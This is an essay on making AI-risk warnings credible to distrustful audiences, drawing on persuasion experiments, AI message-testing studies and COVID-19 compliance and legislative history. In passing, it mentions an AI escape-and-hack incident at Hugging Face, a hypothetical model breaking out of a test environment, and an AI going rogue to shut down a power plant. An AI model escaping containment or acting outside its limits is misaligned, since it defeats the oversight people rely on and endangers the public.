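Psychologists have a general account of when an audience believes someone with a stake in the matter. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) asked people to judge a politician who argued for protecting the environment. Listeners found him less biased and more persuasive when his background or his audience led them to expect the opposite position. They seem to have reasoned that the facts must be strong for him to say something so inconvenient.

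By this logic, an executive who warns that AI could kill everyone should be unusually believable, because he is criticising his own product. But a listener who thinks that fear sells AI, or helps the company write the rules, expects him to say this, so the warning loses that extra credibility. Many Americans are inclined to see it this way. In a Verasight survey, 43 percent said AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, while 9 percent saw genuine attempts to protect the public. A warning from an employee who resigns should keep more of its credibility.

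None of this requires the warning to backfire, and evidence from other subjects suggests that backfire is rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) gave people factual corrections on many divisive political issues, where they had most reason to expect backfire, and found no correction that made people believe a falsehood more firmly. A warning about the future differs from a correction because nobody can look up the answer, and Merkley's anti-intellectual respondents did move away from the experts' view. But in the AI experiments, a warning that fails to persuade seems mostly to leave people's views unchanged, as the simple Bayesian account of a discounted warning predicts.

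Company warnings could still backfire among the most suspicious people. None of these studies ran the test needed to find out, which is to give a company's own warning to people who already distrust that company and compare their beliefs with those of similar people who heard no warning.

### Support for rules

Support for a law is often harder to change than people's beliefs. The negative messages in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment changed beliefs about AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. One reason may be that many people already supported stricter regulation. The control group averaged 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

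Warnings have even less room to raise support for mild safety rules, because most people already favor them. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent of people wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 81 percent wanted the government to have the power to block a release that posed a risk. Warnings could still increase support for stricter rules, such as a long pause, on which public opinion is more divided.

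An earlier study of 1,200 Americans suggests that the most persuasive message about existential risk from AI depends on the policy being promoted. The study compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages. Fearful messages raised people's estimates of the risk most. All three types increased support for regulation, but hopeful messages increased it most, partly because they also made people more confident that regulation would work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

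The result for hope matters especially for people who distrust government. Bullock and colleagues found that people who believed governments could regulate AI were more likely to support slowing it, and a frightening message does nothing to reassure someone who thinks officials would regulate it badly. The hope study reports averages for all participants, so it doesn't show whether hope works on people with these doubts.

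The wording of the proposal may help too. The conservatives in Engagious's groups distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" as an idea, but they grudgingly accepted specific measures. Engagious tested six:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies report worrying incidents;
- companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips;
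- states may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. This suggests that a bill could win public support even if people don't accept that AI might cause extinction. Liberals had their own doubts about enforcement, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

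People also support rules against catastrophic harms when they can picture the harm. Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent supported them if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent supported them if it gave a student the wrong answer. Voters apparently still support a rule when the harm involves loss of control, provided they are told what the AI did.

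### Willingness to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. They want strong rules and take extinction seriously, but they think warnings about it don't get people to do anything. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State. They give three psychological reasons:

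1. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend the beliefs they already hold.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
3. People engage most with dangers that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They add that three years of famous warnings had produced no mass movement. Americans rarely searched for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

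In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Over 15 questions, the average participant saw each theme about ten times. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

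The method makes people choose between messages, which is closer to politics than rating every worry separately, but it can only rank the messages against one another. A theme scores zero when people choose it as best and worst equally often, so one theme would have come last even if all six had moved people to act. The study had no control group, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative.

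The ranking also casts doubt on their first explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and people responded strongly to the risk of children's suicides, so reminders of death can't be the reason a message fails. In the study of fearful and hopeful messages, fear even made people more likely to look for information about AI risk and discuss it. Remoteness is a better explanation, because people can picture a bomb or a child with a phone more easily than a superintelligence.

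A later trial with better methods supports the ranking. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the most effective harm at 100, so it shows that extinction came last but not how many people the extinction warning moved. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

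The group's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's recent donors. This is relevant because environmental harms ranked highest, although random assignment and a plan published in advance make it hard for a sponsor's hopes to shape the result.

Warnings about jobs ranked first in the American study but did only moderately well in the British one. The countries differ, but Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may explain part of the gap. Participants cared a lot about losing work to AI but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so they could find a warning about jobs compelling without seeing anything to ask of politicians.

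Protests so far fit the pessimistic view of extinction warnings. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, counted around 300 people at a march in London in February 2026 and described it as the largest protest ever to focus only on AI's risks. PauseAI shared even this march equally with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms.

Other evidence has become outdated faster. In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong sign of growing public concern about existential risk. By September 2026 there was one, at least among American liberals, and the Hugging Face incident had given campaigners a concrete story they did not have when researchers tested the messages. An extinction message that starts with a real escape and hack might score better than one about a hypothetical superintelligence. Engagious's focus groups suggest this, but they measured reactions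 to a script, not whether people signed petitions or how they voted.

Toscano and Stone tried to measure how a candidate's position on AI affects votes, which matter most to a legislator. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and chose the party and position at random. Both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted AI companies to be liable for harms to children. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting what would change their vote. They also did not test a candidate who campaigned on catastrophic risk, so the experiment can't show whether such a candidate would win fewer votes.

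The least certain part of the case for concrete messages is what happens after people mobilise. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about jobs and children to create demand for broader measures against AI's risks. Engagious's script led people from present problems to future catastrophes and then to rules for the most powerful systems, but its participants already supported those rules. None of these experiments tracked whether petitioners' concern about chatbots and children grew into support for testing frontier models. A legislature could satisfy these petitioners with a law on chatbots without regulating frontier developers.

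## Experiments on reaching people who distrust the speaker

Even a well-chosen warning about AI will reach some people who have already heard that such warnings are a scheme. Psychologists have studied this kind of distrust mostly with vaccines and climate change, because people have long accused drug companies and climate scientists of making things up for money. A few minutes of exposure to a conspiracy theory can make people less willing to act, and researchers have tested several ways to persuade doubters.

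### What a conspiracy theory does to its audience

Jolley and Douglas (2014), in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, asked 188 Americans to imagine that they had an eight-month-old daughter and to say whether they would vaccinate her against a made-up disease. Some participants first read an article claiming that the vaccine industry misrepresents its data for profit, some read a rebuttal, and a control group read nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to vaccinate was 4.87 after the conspiracy article, 5.47 in the control group and 5.69 after the rebuttal. Differences between the groups accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

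The rebuttal lowered belief in the conspiracy theory below the control group's level but didn't significantly raise the intention to vaccinate. Supporters of an AI law therefore shouldn't assume that refuting the accusation will win them votes.

The damage may also be a little smaller than it looks. Jolley and Douglas dropped people who read too quickly or failed attention checks, which removed 30 percent of those given the conspiracy article but 16 percent of the control group. If careless readers would have answered differently from careful ones, dropping them affected the comparison.

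In *The social consequences of conspiracism*, the same psychologists, Jolley and Douglas, report two experiments on students at a British university. In the first, some of the 168 students read about government plots, such as a plot to kill Princess Diana, and the others read that there were no such plots. Those who read about plots were less inclined to vote, donate to a party or otherwise take part in politics (2.67 against 3.20 out of 7). In the second, 191 students read either an article claiming that climate change was a hoax by scientists chasing funding, a rebuttal of that claim, or nothing. Compared with reading nothing, the hoax article lowered students' intention to cut their carbon footprint (3.36 against 3.81) and their interest in politics (2.62 against 3.14), although it did not explicitly accuse the government of anything. These effects explain 4 to 6 percent of the variation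 in students' answers.

Surprisingly, neither article measurably reduced trust. Readers instead felt more powerless, as if a few people run the world and nobody else can do much about it. The researchers measured this feeling and readers' intentions in the same sitting, so they can't be sure that feeling powerless caused the lower intentions. But if it did, someone who hears that AI warnings are a billionaires' plot might still want AI regulated and stop thinking that her vote could help. That would hurt a bill most when legislators are deciding what to spend time on.

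All these experiments measured intentions within minutes. *The conspiracy-effect* (van der Linden, 2015) also measured an action, by inviting 310 Americans to sign an online petition against global warming. Beforehand, one group watched two minutes of the conspiracy film *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, another watched a United Nations video about climate action, and a control group solved a word puzzle. The paper reports that 23 percent signed after the conspiracy video and 34 percent in the control group, but those figures are each group's share of all the signatures. In the same data, the signing rates were 20 percent after the conspiracy video, 26.5 percent in the control group and 39 percent after the United Nations video. The difference between the conspiracy and control groups could easily be chance. The paper's headline result, a 61 percent drop in the odds of signing, fits the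 comparison with the United Nations video, not the control group.

There is better evidence that the conspiracy video lowered people's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate, from 70 to 61 percent. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes later research in which van der Linden linked misinformation to lower perceived agreement among scientists, and through that to less support for public action, even in a fairly liberal sample. AI researchers disagree much more about extinction than climate scientists do about warming, so an accuser has less agreement to hide.

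### Admitting drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on whether officials can get more people to accept a vaccine by playing down its side effects. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague reassurance about a vaccine or a clear account of its features, which were good in some versions and bad in others. Clear information about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

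People probably notice vagueness and suspect that someone is misleading them, as Petersen explains in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. He adds that doubts based on real drawbacks are easier to deal with because an official can answer them.

Honesty about risks doesn't always reduce acceptance. The Communication Initiative's *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* covers two British experiments in which information about side effects barely changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. However, such honesty can also increase trust only slightly. In a trial of 2,928 British adults, which The Communication Initiative also summarises, researchers compared a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service's website with messages that balanced risks and benefits. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School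 of Public Health, people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found the balanced messages slightly more trustworthy.

Vaccine sceptics themselves complain about poor explanations. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61 percent of those said key information was missing. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, but their answers are consistent with Petersen's results.

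Admitting uncertainty, a related remedy, has a less consistent record. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024) review studies in which it helped, others in which it caused confusion and mistrust, and others with no clear pattern. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* describes an experiment in which a statement stressing uncertainty about vaccine safety lowered people's intention to vaccinate, whichever party they supported. The benefit may come later, when conflicting news arrives. In an experiment on official vaccine announcements, people who had heard a confident forecast lost more trust after such news than those who had heard an uncertain one.

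For AI, the drawbacks worth admitting are mostly those of the proposed rule, which could delay useful products or give officials power that they use badly. Admitting them may reduce support for a bill in the short term. That makes it a poor choice for a campaigner who needs to win a single vote, but a better one for a safety agency, which has to be believed for years and will eventually raise a false alarm.

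### Warning people about manipulation in advance

Another remedy is to explain a misleading technique before people encounter it, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking. In theory, people who have seen a weak example of a trick, with an explanation, will recognise it later. The climate communication researcher John Cook tested this with Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker in 2017. They told people how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to create doubt about smoking, then showed them climate misinformation that also used fake experts. The explanation largely protected people from the misinformation, even though it didn't mention climate change.

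There is less evidence about conspiracy theories in particular. The review *Conspiracy narratives and vaccine hesitancy* found 12 studies of remedies, only two of which tested warning people in advance.

This remedy is awkward to apply to AI because critics of the risk warnings have already used it. When Kayser-Bril compares AI executives to the cigarette companies, he teaches readers much the same lesson as Cook did, but to protect them from the AI companies' warnings. Anyone who now warns the public about people who call AI risk a scheme is asking it to choose between two warnings about manipulation, and a listener who distrusts everybody may well reject both.

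It would probably be better to teach a test that applies to both sides, such as asking what evidence would change the speaker's mind. This would undermine only accusations that no evidence could count against, without weakening warranted suspicion. No experiment in this literature has tried this approach on the topic of AI.

### Messengers from the audience's own side

Telling people what most experts think works less well on those who dislike the experts. In a doctoral thesis, Cook found that information about scientific agreement generally made people more accepting of climate science but could be counterproductive among a small group with strong conservative beliefs. One response is to have a different speaker present the same facts. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) attributed corrections of climate misinformation to different sources and found that Republicans were the most persuasive, because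 they were speaking against their party's apparent interest.

*Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* cites evidence that publicising Donald Trump's support for vaccination raised vaccination rates, which measure behaviour rather than opinion. Surprise probably helped, as it did for the politician in Eagly and colleagues' experiment.

The right messenger on AI is harder to identify. Some Democrats and some Republicans call the warnings a scheme, but they suspect different things. Sacks's followers might listen to a venture capitalist who had opposed state AI laws and changed his mind, but Stoller's readers would see him as another insider and might prefer a critic of monopolies. Futrelle's warning to The Nation's left-wing readers is an example of this approach, though nobody knows how many of them it persuaded.

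People also decide who is on their side. Other Republicans may soon see a Republican who campaigns for AI regulation as a friend of the AI companies, particularly if he accepts money from a group that Moskovitz funds. An experiment that introduces a messenger for two minutes can't measure how long he would stay credible in a real campaign.

### Factual dialogue with an AI

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot could weaken a firm belief in a conspiracy theory, which many psychologists had assumed was impossible. Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found convincing and gave her reasons, and the AI answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell substantially, and the change lasted at least two months.

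*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why this works by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans rated their belief in their chosen theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their average rating beforehand was about 82. The table shows how far belief fell in the main versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
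|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI used stories and sympathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11, and had little effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so knowing the AI's intention might still weaken the effect somewhat.

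The second experiment used a newer model and a control group that talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message written for the participant, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23 percent leaned against it after the full dialogue. Most of the others still believed it, though with less confidence.

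These effects are large for this kind of research, but the outcome measured was belief. Jolley and Douglas's rebuttal also changed belief, without changing what people intended to do. A person who becomes less sure that AI warnings are a scheme might still not care about an AI safety bill.

### When the AI's maker is the suspect

Both experiments used models made by OpenAI. The company had no obvious stake in most of the theories that participants described, but it would have a large one in a conversation about whether AI companies exaggerate danger for profit. One of the AI's arguments in the study was that "motive is not evidence and capability alone is not evidence." That is a reasonable reply to someone who suspects billionaires in general, but if ChatGPT said it about OpenAI, it could sound like the company defending itself.

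Two findings suggest the remedy could still work. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that the dialogue lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the effect was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. If people are persuaded mainly by evidence, and can check it, the speaker's identity should matter less.

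But people can distrust AI without suspecting its maker. Participants rated their general trust in "new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale, and someone could give a low rating because chatbots make mistakes. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 2 more points of persuasion, and participants whom the AI failed to persuade sometimes complained that it was biased. Both findings suggest that a direct conflict of interest would reduce the effect, though by how much is unknown. Someone like Strom, who thinks the plan is to control what AI presents as reality, might see an AI's attempt to argue him out of this belief as the best evidence for it.

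The facts about AI are also less one-sided than those about the moon landing, where a chatbot can answer a sceptic without conceding much. An honest chatbot discussing AI has to admit that a few donors paid for a network of advisers in Washington, that Anthropic's staff stood to become rich, and that companies do lobby for rules that suit them. It could then point to Amodei's conversation in 2013 and the equity that Kokotajlo risked. At best, such a dialogue would narrow the sceptic's suspicion. A company that trained its model to remove all suspicion would be doing roughly what its critics accuse it of.

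The single-message result offers a way around the problem, because the AI doesn't have to be involved. A journalist or librarian who doubts the companies could collect the evidence, check it and write the reply herself. Costello and colleagues think humans might do as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence. But a human can't easily write replies for millions of people who each have their own version of the accusation.

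### Rewriting a company's warning

An imaginary AI company might publish a warning like this:

> Advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity. As a leader in AI safety, we take these risks seriously and call on governments to work with us on sensible regulation.

A suspicious reader can find every version of the accusation in it. The company sounds powerful, offers nothing to check, and asks to help write the rules. The same company could write this instead:

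> We sell AI, and it helps our sales if people think AI is powerful. The law we propose would cost us money, though it might cost our closest rivals more. We think that AI could escape human control within ten years and kill a great many people. We don't know how likely this is. Our researchers' estimates run from 1 to 30 percent, and some experts elsewhere think the danger is negligible. In June our newest model broke out of a test environment. Three outside groups have the full records and can publish what they find without our permission. Congress should require us, and every developer that spends as much on training as we do, to pass an independent safety test before releasing a model. A public agency should be able to stop us if we fail.

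None of the experiments tested this combination. The evidence for the separate changes varies.

| Change | Nearest experimental evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the company's interest | Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss of persuasion when people knew that the AI meant to persuade them | That admitting a financial motive is equally harmless, or helps |
| State the uncertainty | Mixed results on trust; some protection when later news conflicts with the forecast | That a suspected company benefits as a health authority might |
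| Name a check that outsiders can perform | Factual evidence persuaded people much better than appeals without it | That people give credit for records they will never read themselves |
| Ask for a rule that binds the company | Eagly and colleagues' politician was more persuasive when he took an unexpected position | That people believe the rule would really hurt the company |

The best-supported part of the rewrite is its use of facts. The incident in June gives readers something to think about besides the company's character, as the Hugging Face story did for Engagious's focus groups.

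The changes also differ in how easily a dishonest company could copy them. It could admit an interest and some uncertainty without giving anything up, and if frank admissions began to work, public relations departments would soon learn to write them. Giving outsiders records that they can publish is riskier for a company with something to hide. Asking for a binding rule could burden a company only if the rule might pass and the company does not already meet it, so it is worth checking what the company's lobbyists say about the actual bill.

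The rewrite may frighten people less, since it gives a wide range of estimates and mentions experts who disagree. Opponents could also quote its opening sentence alone as an admission that the company benefits from fear. The company would have to decide whether that is worse than letting only its critics say that it benefits.

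## COVID-19: distrust, compliance and the laws that followed

The experiments on distrust mostly measured what people believed or intended a few minutes after reading something. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people had to decide every day for months whether to obey rules based on expert warnings. Legislators then decided which powers health officials should keep. The pandemic is useful evidence about compliance and durability, the last two of the four stages a safety rule must pass. Some people who dismiss AI warnings already make the comparison with COVID-19, as Strom did when he wrote of "the COVID playbook".

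### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Before 2020, experts had scored most countries on pandemic preparedness, but the scores were poor predictors of what happened. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for the seasons, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. Then they checked whether the adjusted rates varied with 28 other features, including preparedness, hospital beds and several kinds of trust.

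Countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections, but better-prepared countries did not. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every country below it would have prevented about 13 percent of the world's infections (plausible range 6 to 18 percent). Raising trust in other people to Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 percent (24 to 51 percent).

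The link between trust and infections may reflect something else, because Bollyky and colleagues tested the 28 features one at a time. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and income inequality, and corrupt countries had more infections too. The infection figures are also estimates, which the researchers modelled from deaths, hospital counts and reported cases.

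It is also unclear whether trust worked through compliance. In richer countries, trust was associated with higher vaccination rates, but the link between trust and infections existed before vaccines were available. People reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, but Bollyky and colleagues report no such result for trust. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied a smaller group of mainly advanced countries and found that trust in government and trust between people were both associated with fewer deaths, which makes the overall pattern more believable but does not explain it.

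### Who followed the rules

Surveys of individuals measure compliance more directly. For *Trust in Scientists in Times of Pandemic*, Algan, Cohen and colleagues collected about 54,000 responses in 12 countries between March and December 2020. They asked how often people took precautions such as keeping their distance and avoiding busy places, and turned the answers into an index from 0 to 1. They made a similar index of support for restrictions such as school closures and curfews. The table shows how people who trusted each group differed from people who didn't, after adjusting for the other kinds of trust, politics, health, income and other characteristics.

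| People who trusted | Support for restrictions (0 to 1) | Compliance (0 to 1) | Share willing to be vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | +0.07 | +0.09 | +23 points |
| The government | +0.02 | +0.02 | +10 points |
| Other people | −0.02 | −0.01 | Higher |

Trust in scientists mattered most, especially in the United States, where it was associated with a compliance score 0.13 higher. But people who distrusted scientists still reported doing most of what scientists asked, with an average compliance score of 0.73 across the 12 countries. However, only 28 percent of them were willing to be vaccinated.

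Algan and colleagues also followed some of the same people over time. When people stopped trusting scientists, their compliance fell by 0.04, less than half the gap between people who trusted scientists and people who didn't. Much of that gap therefore probably reflects lasting differences between people. Even the 0.04 drop could partly reflect an effect of compliance on trust, since someone tired of staying at home has a motive to decide that the scientists are wrong.

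Trust in government affected compliance differently across countries. In the United States and Brazil, people who trusted the government complied less, because Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro spoke out against restrictions. People seem to have followed whichever authority they trusted, so trust in government increased compliance only when the government agreed with the scientists.

In the December survey, Algan and colleagues asked people whether they would wear a mask at home, and varied at random who recommended it. About 20 percent agreed when the recommendation came from their president or prime minister, and about 30 percent when it came from the World Health Organization or Nobel laureates in medicine. The source made no difference in France, where trust in scientists had fallen from 87 to 70 percent since March and more people had come to think that scientists were hiding information.

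These results seem to contradict those of Bollyky and colleagues, who found no significant link between a country's trust in science and its infections, but a large benefit from trust in other people. Timing may explain part of the difference, because their measure of trust in science dates from 2018. The findings on trust in other people are easier to reconcile. In France, people who trusted others were more likely to expect them to keep their distance voluntarily, and so had less reason to want rules. That expectation may well be correct in a country where most people are trustworthy. The French result also supports the theory of Aghion, Algan and colleagues that people who distrust their fellow citizens want more regulation.

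Within the United States, residents' beliefs seem to have mattered more than their governor's party. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* found no significant link between a governor's party and a state's death rate up to July 2022. Republicans governed five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates. But states where a larger share of people had voted for Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths.

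### Real mistakes and imaginary plots

Public health officials gave people some good reasons to doubt them. At the end of February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks and said masks would not protect them. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that everybody cover their faces in public. Officials had learned in the meantime that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But they had also wanted to save scarce masks for hospital staff, and a reasonable person could wonder whether they had first said masks didn't work to discourage people from buying them, rather than because they believed it.

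The CDC reversed its mask advice again in 2021. In May it said vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most places, and in July it asked many of them to start again. This change is easier to defend, because the more contagious Delta variant had spread in between. But the two reversals probably looked the same to people who already distrusted the agency.

*Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Waldman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 officials, legislators, academics and business people about the response in Florida. One emergency manager said that the CDC's change on masks had hardened the views of people who already thought masks were useless. A legislator thought the public health community had "really hurt itself" by keeping strict measures for too long. Distrust of officials was not confined to people who disliked restrictions,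 since several interviewees suspected that the state was hiding data when it removed its public COVID-19 dashboard. The interviews show what people involved in the response believed, but can't establish what ordinary Floridians thought.

Scientists made a different mistake over the origin of the virus. In February 2020, 27 of them published a letter in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran a nonprofit that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The journal published a fuller account of his interests only in June 2021. For several months that year, Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus.

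Nobody had the evidence to rule out a laboratory accident, and by early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA all thought one more likely than not, though with low or moderate confidence. Other American agencies leaned towards a natural origin. The scientists may still be right about the virus's origin, but they made a mistake by treating an open question as a conspiracy theory when one of them had an undisclosed stake in the answer. Calling every accusation against AI companies a conspiracy theory risks the same mistake, because some are partly true.

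Vaccine mandates led people to complain about lost freedom as well as dishonesty. Officials defended mandates partly on the grounds that vaccination protected other people, and some overstated how well it did so. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and the agency had to qualify her remark within days. According to *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes*, in June 2023 House Republicans were still accusing her of misrepresenting the vaccines. The vaccines had saved a great many lives by then, but that didn't show that they stopped people infecting others, which is the better argument for a mandate.

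None of this supports the story that the vaccines contained microchips, which many people linked to Bill Gates. For the story to be true, thousands of scientists, manufacturers and regulators in rival countries would have had to keep the same secret, while laboratories anywhere could examine a vial. (Gates's foundation helped to fund the study by Bollyky and colleagues.) The mistakes over masks and the laboratory probably made such stories easier to believe. But the experiments on vaccine transparency suggest that people whose suspicion was based on those mistakes could have changed their minds if officials had admitted them.

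Politicians also turned the public against the experts. Trump called his own CDC director, Robert Redfield, "confused" about vaccines. An emergency manager in Florida told Waldman and colleagues that nobody argues about the category of a hurricane, but the two parties had "two sets of facts" about COVID-19. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* (Topazian, McGinty and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of adults who thought threatening health officials over business closures was justified rose from 15 to 21 percent between November 2020 and the summer of 2021. Negative views grew even among people with more education and those who trusted science most.

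### What legislatures did to the rules

Most public health powers in the United States belong to the states, and state legislators began cutting them while COVID-19 was still killing large numbers of people. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened these powers, according to KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*. In three more, an executive order, a ballot initiative or a court ruling had a similar effect.

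A narrower count gives a similar number. *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* covers 1,531 bills introduced between January 2021 and May 2022, of which 191 became law. Seventeen of these laws expanded emergency authority and 65 reduced it. Those 65 came from 25 states (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023). Many laws dealt with particular measures instead, and 30 stopped local governments from using measures such as mask mandates.

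The laws that reduced authority typically put a time limit on emergencies, let the legislature end them, or restricted what an emergency order could contain, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research. Individual states went further:

- Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel any health department order against an infectious disease. The governor vetoed the law, and legislators overrode him, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority Dangerous for Public Health* (2021) describes.
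- Idaho let county commissioners veto countywide health orders.
- Kansas and Tennessee gave school boards, not health officials, the power to close schools.
- Montana severely limited quarantine and barred employers, including hospitals, from requiring any vaccine.
- Arkansas banned most mask mandates. The governor signed the law, regretted it and asked for an exception for schools, which legislators refused. A judge then blocked the law.

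Several of these laws kept a power but moved it from appointed experts to elected politicians. This fits the idea that people object more to experts having the last word on a rule than to the rule itself. But moving a power can also weaken it. In Indiana, legislators let county commissioners review health orders, and David Welsh, the health officer of rural Ripley County, told KFF Health News that residents immediately stopped calling him to report violations. They knew the commissioners could overrule him. Doubts about whether the rules would last were enough to weaken compliance, even though nobody had repealed any of them.

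The backlash also removed people who might have defended the rules. Three state health directors resned in North Dakota in 2020, so the state had none to argue against a long list of bills in January 2021. When Renae Moch, the public health director in Bismarck, testified against a ban on mask mandates, she received hate mail and demands for her dismissal. By September 2021, at least 303 public health leaders nationwide had resigned, retired or lost their jobs.

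The pace of legislation later slowed, and *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (2024) concluded that "the tide has already turned". It reported that states enacted 42 more laws on emergency health powers between May 2022 and October 2023, some of which made vaccination easier. Of 196 bills in early 2023 about school vaccine requirements or who may give vaccines, only 11 passed, and eight of those allowed more health workers to vaccinate people. Indiana, which had weakened its health officers in 2021, increased public health funding in 2023.

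In 2025 Florida decided to end its childhood vaccine mandates. Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026), published that June amid worries about hantavirus and Ebola, reports that more than half the states have changed their public health powers since the pandemic and that many have weakened them. At least 15 laws in 11 states now restrict the declaration of a public health emergency. The Trump administration has cut the CDC's budget and staff, and some people who objected to the pandemic response now run health departments, where they may choose not to use the powers that remain.

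Some experts think the legislators were partly right. James Hodge, who directs a centre for public health law at Arizona State University, told NPR that he was "fine" with more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Letting a legislature end an emergency after several months is a reasonable safeguard. Montana's decision to stop hospitals from requiring flu vaccines is much harder to defend, because it had nothing to do with lockdowns.

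### Distrust or party politics?

Some sponsors said plainly that they distrusted experts. Trent Garner, a Republican senator who co-sponsored the Arkansas ban, said it was time to take power from "the so-called experts". But there are three reasons to think that public distrust explains these laws at most in part.

*Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID-19* (2023) compared the 50 states and found that unified Republican control was a strong predictor of limits on emergency powers. It attributes the limits mainly to politicisation and to competition between governors and legislatures, rather than to a backlash against a state's COVID-19 policies. Ambition played a part even within the party. While Idaho's Republican governor was out of the state, his Republican lieutenant governor banned mask mandates, and she later used the ban in her campaign against him. However,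 the study compared characteristics of state governments and did not measure residents' distrust of health officials. Republican voters had become more distrustful, so distrust may have led to the limits through Republican control of state government.

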